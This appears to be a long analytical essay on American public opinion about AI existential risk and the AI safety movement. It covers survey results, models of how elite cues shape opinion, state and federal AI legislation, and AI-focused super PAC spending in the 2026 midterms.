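More people are aware of existential risk from AI, the movement's central idea, than of the movement itself. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports four surveys in which awareness of this risk rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the fourth survey. The rise is more believable than the exact figure, because the measure relied partly on open questions and, according to the post, some participants contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously. People could also have learned about the risk from a film, a chatbot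 or a technology executive without knowing about the movement.

### AI scientists

Hinton and Bengio owe their authority to their standing as AI scientists, so public trust in AI scientists matters to the movement. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) measured this trust by asking probability samples of American adults 13 questions. They asked the same questions about scientists in general and climate scientists. The table gives average scores for six of the questions on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores are more favourable.

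| Quality | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |

People doubted AI scientists' values and trustworthiness more than their skill. Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating mainly to the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, which was AI's lowest score in both 2024 and 2025. But in 2025, AI trailed science in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), so distrust of the scientists seems to matter at least as much.

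It is unclear what this means for the movement. Respondents who think AI research has unintended consequences agree with Hinton, and they probably take "AI scientists" to mean the people who build chatbots, not those who study how chatbots fail. But Hinton helped build the technology, so respondents who think AI scientists don't share their values may not make an exception for him.

Opinions of AI scientists differed little by political ideology. In February 2025, liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 points for science in general. For climate scientists in 2023, the gap was 1.32. This may have changed since. Rutgers University found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. That question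 was about AI, not AI scientists, but the results show how quickly a partisan gap can reverse.

### AI companies and the safety researchers they employ

The public trusts AI companies less than AI scientists. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Gallup found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

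This distrust partly helps the movement, whose members also say that the companies do too little. But many members work for those companies. In September, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who distrusts AI companies could take this as an admission of danger or as marketing. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous.

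Nobody seems to have polled the public on which reaction is more common. The nearest evidence is a June 2026 Verasight poll on the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In that poll, 43% thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit, 9% thought they were mainly for the public's protection, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge. However, the answer that the proposals mainly benefited companies also explained how companies might shape rules in their own favour, which could have attracted people who had never thought about the issue.

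People may support a proposal even when they distrust those making it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. In the same poll, 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing. The companies' involvement had not made the idea unpopular, but it doesn't explain much of the support either, because most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast.

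Public distrust is even less likely to come from the movement's funding. Only 4% of adults claim to have heard of Open Philanthropy, so few could distrust anyone for taking its grants.

An experiment could measure how much these connections reduce trust in the movement. Researchers would show all participants the same warning about AI, randomly attributed to an Anthropic employee, a former employee who had resigned in protest, a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy, or a university professor. If participants believed the professor much more than the employee, the movement would have a good reason to keep its distance from the companies.

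### Who should judge whether a model is safe?

Most Americans have no view on whether the government or Anthropic is the better judge of a model's safety. Verasight asked 1,690 adults to choose between the two during a public dispute between the company and the Trump administration. Although the question began with "if you had to pick", 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Those with an opinion preferred the government by about two to one (30% to 14%). Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, and Democrats also preferred it, even though Trump was running it.

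Anthropic may have lost partly because many people didn't know the company. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's loss still suggests that a company's reputation for caution matters little to the public, since more people chose the government even though most Americans had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI.

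People tend to favor independent experts when pollsters offer them as an option. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests. Fathom (2025), an AI policy group, found that Americans trusted independent experts far more than government or industry to provide oversight. But the 1,601 Californians surveyed by Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted industry as well as civil society, universities and government to help develop safety guardrails.

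The closest thing to a survey question about the movement comes from one of its own organisations, the Future of Life Institute, which published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The 2,000 adults surveyed said whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers came first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute reports that 69% named university researchers, non-profit researchers or international bodies among their most trusted sources.

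The category "AI researchers at non-profits" would include MIRI and METR, but also Gebru's institute and others that see the movement as a threat. A respondent could choose it while thinking of any of these groups, or of none. "Independent experts" is just as ambiguous. Almost everyone likes independence, but Sacks and METR disagreed about whether a particular group of experts had it.

### Does anger at AI become support for the movement?

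People can evidently become much angrier about data centers without becoming much keener on AI regulation or more pessimistic about AI. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, opposition to local data centers jumped, but demand for more regulation barely changed. Among people who answered both surveys, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance. These results are a reason to doubt campaigners when they treat every sign of anger at AI as support for their cause.

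Jobs and children's safety seem to shape opinion of AI more than electricity bills do. In Annenberg's surveys, about six in ten expected AI to be bad for children's safety online and for jobs, but only 38% expected it to be bad for household utility costs, and 26% weren't sure. Electricity bills matter most to people who already oppose data centers. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. Economic fear may cause that wider pessimism, but people who already dislike AI may also expect it to do harm in every area.

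In the spring, Annenberg found that 29% of adults, or about 41% of those who were working, were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. Both figures are well below the share who expected AI to damage employment in general.

The people most worried about AI are also harder than average for the movement to win over. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of adults who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all adults. Their distrust presumably extends to the movement.

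### Do warnings about extinction mobilise people?

Some campaigners have concluded that the movement should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of prominent warnings have produced no mass mobilisation. They suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly on AI risk.

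Its main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children were the most consistent, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

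This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. If 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50% would sign after reading about extinction, extinction could rank last even though half would sign. The test shows that people found the other messages more compelling than warnings about extinction, but it can't show that those warnings fail, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask anyone to sign a real petition or call a legislator.

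The winning theme, jobs, can be compelling without leading people to contact their representatives. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action. They often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

Warnings about extinction affect some people, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the Harvard audience showed. But CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity in October 2026, about the same as in August 2025, despite a year of warnings and real incidents. Most people who can be persuaded that the danger exists may already believe in it but lack a reason to put it ahead of the cost of living.

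The public doesn't divide AI's dangers as sharply as academics and campaigners do, so the choice of message may matter less than those arguing about it think. In Elsey and Moss's *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025), about 2,800 people rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. A statement about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, one about severe dangers averaged 1.2, and one that put ethical problems ahead of speculative harms averaged 1.0. People who agreed with any one of these tended to agree with the others. A call to accelerate AI averaged −0.3.

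This makes it easier for the movement to start with everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues hope, for example, that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to mandatory testing, outside audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that it could just as easily lead to age limits on chatbots. Some people in the movement already emphasize everyday harms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters that the pressing concern was that AI could take people's jobs or threaten their health and safety.

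### Can hostility to AI help the movement anyway?

Some people who worry about existential risk welcome public hostility to AI even when they disagree with the reasons for it. They argue that employees in an unpopular industry are more willing to speak out about dangerous practices if they expect the public to thank them. Companies in such an industry also spend more on safety, or at least on appearing safe, and ambitious prosecutors and legislators see them as easy targets. Public pressure is also more effective at blocking things than at starting them, which suits people who want AI to slow down.

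The local votes against data centers support this argument, since towns blocked or restricted projects for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. CNA reports that 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, which gives politicians a reason to pay attention too.

Others in the movement think the hostility could backfire. Many people who dislike AI believe that superintelligence is a story companies tell to make their products sound impressive, while the movement wants them to take it seriously. Poorly informed attacks on AI may also drive its users towards the people who want to speed up its development. And an angry public may be satisfied with a law that punishes the industry without making advanced models safer.

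Both sides are probably right about different measures. Hostility can stop a construction project or delay a product, and it would help a campaign for a pause. Mandatory testing takes more patience than hostility alone provides, because legislators have to agree on standards, find auditors and pay for them every year.

The movement could benefit from this anger even if people never hear of it. The public as a whole does not share the distrust that some academics, investors and journalists feel, mainly because most people are unfamiliar with the movement. Unfamiliarity is not trust either, so the large majorities for regulation are not evidence of public confidence in the people who campaign for it.

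## Does elite opposition sway the public or block the rules it supports?

There is little sign that opponents of AI rules have persuaded voters to stop wanting them. Most Republicans still favour regulation after nearly two years under a Republican president who opposes binding rules. Opponents have succeeded in blocking bills that voters still want in Washington, but have had less success in the states. Distrust of the AI safety movement is probably not the main reason bills get blocked.

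### How elites can shape opinion

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people seldom have a fixed position on an issue and instead form one when asked, using whichever ideas come to mind most easily.

A message can affect people's survey answers only if they receive it, and those who follow politics closely receive more messages. People then accept or reject each message they receive. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, explains that people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Elite cues, which are signals from a party or public figure, help them notice. A Republican might accept an argument for auditing AI companies from a stranger but reject the same argument from Bernie Sanders. When people answer a survey, they average over the ideas that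 are most accessible to them at the time, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Suppose a Republican has accepted three arguments for regulating AI and one against. If he answers a survey question based on whichever argument comes to mind first, he supports regulation three times out of four. He then hears Donald Trump make two more arguments against regulation and accepts both. His chance of supporting regulation falls to half, although he still believes everything he believed before.

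How elite opinion affects the public as a whole depends on whether leaders agree. When no prominent figure objects to a policy, attentive people in both parties have little reason to resist it. Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* opens with an example, Richard Nixon's 1971 announcement of wage and price controls, which commentators across the political spectrum welcomed. When leaders divide, attentive people follow their own side and inattentive people hardly move. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals supported the war while most leaders did, and turned against it once liberal politicians had.

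In a hypothetical AI example, 30 of 100 Democrats and 30 of 100 Republicans follow politics closely. In each party, mandatory testing has 60% support among both these attentive members and the rest. Democratic leaders then endorse testing and Republican leaders attack it. Half of the attentive Republicans who supported testing change their minds, as do half of the attentive Democrats who opposed it. Support is now 80% among attentive Democrats and 30% among attentive Republicans, but still 60% among everyone else. Overall, 66% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans support testing, a gap of only 15 points.

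If party cues have shaped opinion on AI in this way, Republican support for rules should have fallen since Trump returned to office, and fallen most among Republicans who follow the news.

In a later essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller defended the model but conceded that his book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape. Fear of losing a job, or of what a chatbot might tell one's child, could well be such an opinion.

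### Have the parties moved apart?

AI was not a partisan issue at first. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, describes broad support in both parties for early AI policy, including some of the more controversial regulation. One reason was that party leaders had not yet given their supporters cues on the issue. In July 2024, 48% of Trump voters and 48% of Biden voters preferred protecting Americans from AI's harms to beating China, according to *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024).

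Party leaders have since divided, though not completely. The table gives party breakdowns from before and after Trump's return to office.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Prefer protection from AI's harms to beating China, by presidential vote | 48% | 48% |
| April 2025 | AI should be strictly regulated, Eichen and colleagues | 66% | 54% |
| February 2026 | Favour regulating AI, Vanderbilt | 56% | 61% |
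| July–August 2026 | AI should be strictly regulated, Rutgers University | 62% | 57% |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly, AP-NORC | 76% | 54% |
| October 2026 | The federal government is not doing enough, ABC News | 80% | 54% |

Republican support for rules has not visibly fallen. The gap between the parties on strict regulation was 12 points in April 2025 and five in the summer of 2026. The two polls came from different pollsters and asked different questions, so the gap may not have narrowed, but a large Republican shift against regulation would probably have shown up. The wider gaps in the last two rows are on questions about the current pace of AI and the current government, not whether there should be rules.

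The April 2025 figures come from Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. They describe the two parties as of one mind, which overstates their agreement given the 12-point gap. They add that party made no significant difference after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But much of what separates Democrats from Republicans is ideology, so controlling for it removes part of the partisan divide they were looking for.

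Enthusiasm for AI has followed party more closely than support for rules has. In 2023, AI Impacts noted that Democrats tended to be more optimistic about AI. From December 2024, Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did, according to *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that tracks American opinion daily. The project suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. The timing fits that explanation better than persuasion, because Trump had won the election by then but had not yet taken office or changed any policy.

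Some evidence also suggests that the public could split further along party lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They sorted people into four groups by how they expected AI to affect prices, product quality and jobs. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted rules to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs matched party lines fairly well, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit them.

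Trump's opposition may not have moved more Republicans partly because they hear different views from other Republican leaders. Josh Hawley and Jay Obernolte have proposed binding rules, and 17 Republican governors opposed a ban on state AI laws. Zaller's theory holds that people who hear both sides from their own party end up with arguments for both. Republicans' steady poll numbers therefore don't refute the theory, since Republican leaders have never united against regulation. In May 2026, Dean Ball, the lead author of the Trump administration's AI plan, told Politico that most Republican voters were not accepting the idea that no regulation was best.

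Many voters may also not know where their party stands. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but people can hear a lot about chatbots and still not know Trump's position on mandatory audits. The table doesn't separate people who follow politics from people who don't, so it can't show whether attentive Republicans have begun to change their views.

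### Experiments with messages and messengers

Experiments can test persuasion more directly than polls, because researchers decide at random who hears which message. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. An optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, a pessimistic version warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. A control group read nothing.

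In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement, which argued for leaving AI alone, lowered that share by 2.6 points. That would still leave a clear majority for intervention. The balanced statement raised the share by 4.0 points and the pessimistic one by 6.7.

Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign a real petition on Change.org, with a choice of optimistic, balanced and pessimistic texts. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness by about three percentage points. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign.

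The statements also brought people's views closer together, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology and the optimistic one had more effect on those who started out negative. When party leaders divide, the public's views move further apart, but the politician in the experiment had no party, so participants had no cue about which arguments to resist. Battiston and colleagues think this convergence helps explain why parties had said so little about AI, since politicians looking for a divisive issue would not find one there. By the autumn of 2026, many candidates had changed their minds about whether AI could be such an issue.

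A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that argues for holding AI companies liable, did use real names. In *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, the institute reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the statements differed in content, so voters may have been responding to what each man said or to who he was.

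To separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of its source, researchers have to vary the two independently. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an American experiment that randomly varies both in messages about AI, covering racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. Researchers could do the same for AI safety measures by describing mandatory testing to a sample of Republicans and telling a random half that Trump opposes it, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

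Research on other issues suggests that Trump's name would have some effect. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* found that people changed their positions to match his cues. When Republicans cared about an issue, they were less willing to follow him to a liberal position but more willing to follow him to a conservative one. Opposing business regulation is a conservative position, so if AI becomes more important to Republican voters and Trump makes his opposition to mandatory rules better known, their support for those rules could fall rather than harden.

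### Whose preferences become law?

Public support for a rule matters less if legislators do not respond to it. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of whether legislators respond to public opinion. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within about four years. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for and against the change.

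Gilens and Page then put the preferences of all three groups in one statistical model. The preferences of affluent people and of interest groups had a substantial effect on policy, while the preferences of middle-income people had almost none.

The main objection is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same thing. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed in about 90% of cases. In the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. With so few disagreements, it is hard to use a model to work out which group is influencing policy. Gilens and Page could answer that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too are lucky rather than powerful. That is a fair point about democracy, but it matters less to whether a popular bill passes.

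The two income groups also seem to agree on AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people with high incomes were if anything more likely to say that AI needs regulation. A conflict between the rich and everyone else therefore poorly explains the lack of federal rules, although a few very rich investors oppose them.

A more relevant result from Gilens and Page is that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. American institutions make it hard to pass anything, so it isn't surprising when a popular AI rule fails. Attributing that failure to distrust of the AI safety movement requires evidence that AI rules fail more often than other popular proposals, or for different reasons.

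### The moratorium and the state laws

The clearest vote in Congress on AI regulation went the way most voters would have wanted. In 2025, Trump's tax and spending bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

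Eichen and colleagues point out that this put lawmakers in line with public opinion, but are careful not to say that public opinion was the cause. The Senate was also less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart. The governors, state legislators and attorneys general who campaigned against it had their own reason to oppose it, since it would have taken away some of their power.

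The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Republicans tried again and failed to override state AI laws before Trump turned to an executive order. In the order, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes a poll of 2,257 likely voters that the campaign group Demand Progress had published a week earlier. In it, 61% of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws, and 15% said they would be more likely to. People may exaggerate when they answer questions like this, but a Democratic politician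 would have seen little to gain from helping Trump block state laws.

Meanwhile, 1,134 AI bills were introduced in state legislatures in 2025, and 131 became law. This count comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, and is cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It covers AI bills in general, so it doesn't show how many of the laws deal with severe risks. California and New York have passed the best-known laws on advanced models.

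The industry does not always succeed in blocking state AI laws. In 2026, CCIA spoke against a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a March hearing and asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it, but he signed it. Opponents had more success in Colorado. The state had passed a wide-ranging AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a lighter law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

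Congress has passed no comparable law for developers of advanced AI. Its Republican leaders concentrated on promoting the technology, as Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) explains. Congress also hasn't given the industry the national standard it wants. The administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. Gridlock in Congress therefore protects AI companies from federal rules but leaves them exposed to state laws.

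### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the November 2026 midterms. Super PACs are political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Public First, which supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won. It reports 41 wins among the 48 backed by Leading the Future, with two of that group's races still undecided at the time.

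Those win rates, 59% and 85%, are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, 42 would be expected to win without it, one more than actually did. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who received none.

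Supporting likely winners can still make sense for a donor who wants access to them, but it doesn't guarantee their votes. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". The network also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then publicly backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

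The results are also a poor measure of what voters thought about AI, since most of the ads were about other issues. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that both networks largely avoided AI in their television and digital advertising. Other groups did mention it, including Guardrails Alliance, which attacked candidates from both parties over their positions on AI.

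The most expensive fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation. Even so, a legislator elsewhere could read Bores's defeat as a warning that writing an AI law brings millions of dollars in attack ads.

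The Bores race mobilised AI safety advocates and angered employees at OpenAI before Greg Brockman dropped his second donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In South Carolina, Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, in a state that Republicans usually win easily. NDTV Profit puts the group's spending at more than $4.1 million, and Stan puts it at $4.8 million across two linked super PACs. The AI industry was itself an issue in the race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

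The upset can't be credited to AI alone. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, and most of the Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost. The two contests are more useful as evidence against the simple view that money decides elections. In Manhattan, the better-funded side of the AI fight lost, and in South Carolina, a favourite lost in a bad year for her party despite millions of dollars in support.

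Neither network directly represents ordinary voters. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, provide part of Public First's money. Both networks promote AI in general but differ over how to regulate it, so their contest was largely between two groups of wealthy technology donors. Musk spent more than either network, over $445 million, though not mainly on AI policy.

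Public First helped elect some committed supporters of regulation to Congress, including Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original AI law. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's spending. Leading the Future's spokesman replied that no AI regulation can pass the Senate without 60 votes.

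### Since the election

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a binding AI safety law, and the new members had not yet taken office. The bill with the best claim to support from both parties was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated as a draft in June and introduced on July 23. It applies only to developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which leaves out nearly every start-up. In exchange for federal duties such as audits and incident reporting, it would stop states from imposing new obligations of the same kind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's limit on states would last three years and that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

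Trahan's rewrite, which she outlined on November 19, would override only weaker state laws, so the industry would lose much of what it hoped to gain from the bill.

The Senate has moved faster on electricity. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 9 it voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy and permitting bill whose provisions include protecting households from some of the costs of powering data centers. The bill still needed a final vote. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip export limits to the yearly defence bill. The first measure responds to higher electricity bills and the second to competition with China, and neither requires anyone to test an AI model.

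Democrats have also started to disagree about procedure. Some of their incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority. That kind of delay has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of AI or of the people who warn about it.

Trump remains the largest obstacle. Giella reports that before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so even a bill they all supported would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, so that Trump couldn't veto the rules without vetoing the rest of the bill. Sanders thinks Trump might still be persuadable,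 and in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) he calls Trump a good politician who "changes his mind every day".

### Why is there no binding federal law?

Several states have passed AI laws despite facing three of the same obstacles as Congress. Critics of the AI safety movement write for a national audience, companies lobby in state capitals too, and there is no reason to think that AI decides many more votes in state elections than in federal ones. So none of these obstacles is enough to stop a law by itself. The biggest differences in Washington are that a president who opposes mandatory rules can veto a bill and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

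Trump's argument is mainly about China. At an event with technology executives in September, he said that a race has a winner and a loser and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead. This focus on China is also consistent with the difference between Congress and the states, since governors are not responsible for competing with China. Competition with China may not be Trump's only motive. He has talked about AI making states rich, and his administration let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with an overriding aim of keeping China behind.

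Industry lobbying probably matters more than the midterm results suggest. Companies publicly lost several elections, but a lobbyist who wants to block a law needs to persuade only one committee chair, 41 senators or the president. The influence that Andreessen's firm reportedly has in the White House would therefore help it more than winning safe seats. It is hard to tell how much that influence has changed policy, because officials seldom say they dropped a rule at a company's request.

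Blocking AI rules carries little political risk, because most voters still put other issues first. The vote on data center costs fits this explanation well, because Congress acted on the part of the subject that angered voters most. Congress had also acted on a specific and easily understood harm in 2025, when it passed, and Trump signed, a law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

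Disagreement over which AI rules to pass has become a bigger problem as more politicians accept that there should be some. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel in Washington with Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, and the heads of CCIA and EPIC. They agreed that AI needs more oversight, but not on whether federal law should replace state law. Fiefia objected even to a three-year limit on the states, calling it "a lifetime in AI", while the head of CCIA wanted one standard for the whole country. The two men could both support incident reporting and still disagree about the FRONTIER Act.

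The strongest case that distrust of the AI safety movement blocks rules is in the White House, where David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan attacked the movement while advising a president who could block its proposals. But both men also object to the rules themselves. Showing that distrust made the difference would require finding officials who rejected a measure from the movement but would have accepted it from someone else. Many officials are on record as disliking the movement or regulation, but there is very little public evidence to separate the effects of these two motives.

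A vote on Trahan's bill in the new Congress would provide some of the missing evidence. If Republicans who accept audits vote against it because it leaves stricter state laws in place, the dispute over who makes the rules will have mattered more than distrust. If Trump vetoes the bill, his reasons and any override vote would also be informative, particularly the votes of Republicans whose voters want strict rules.
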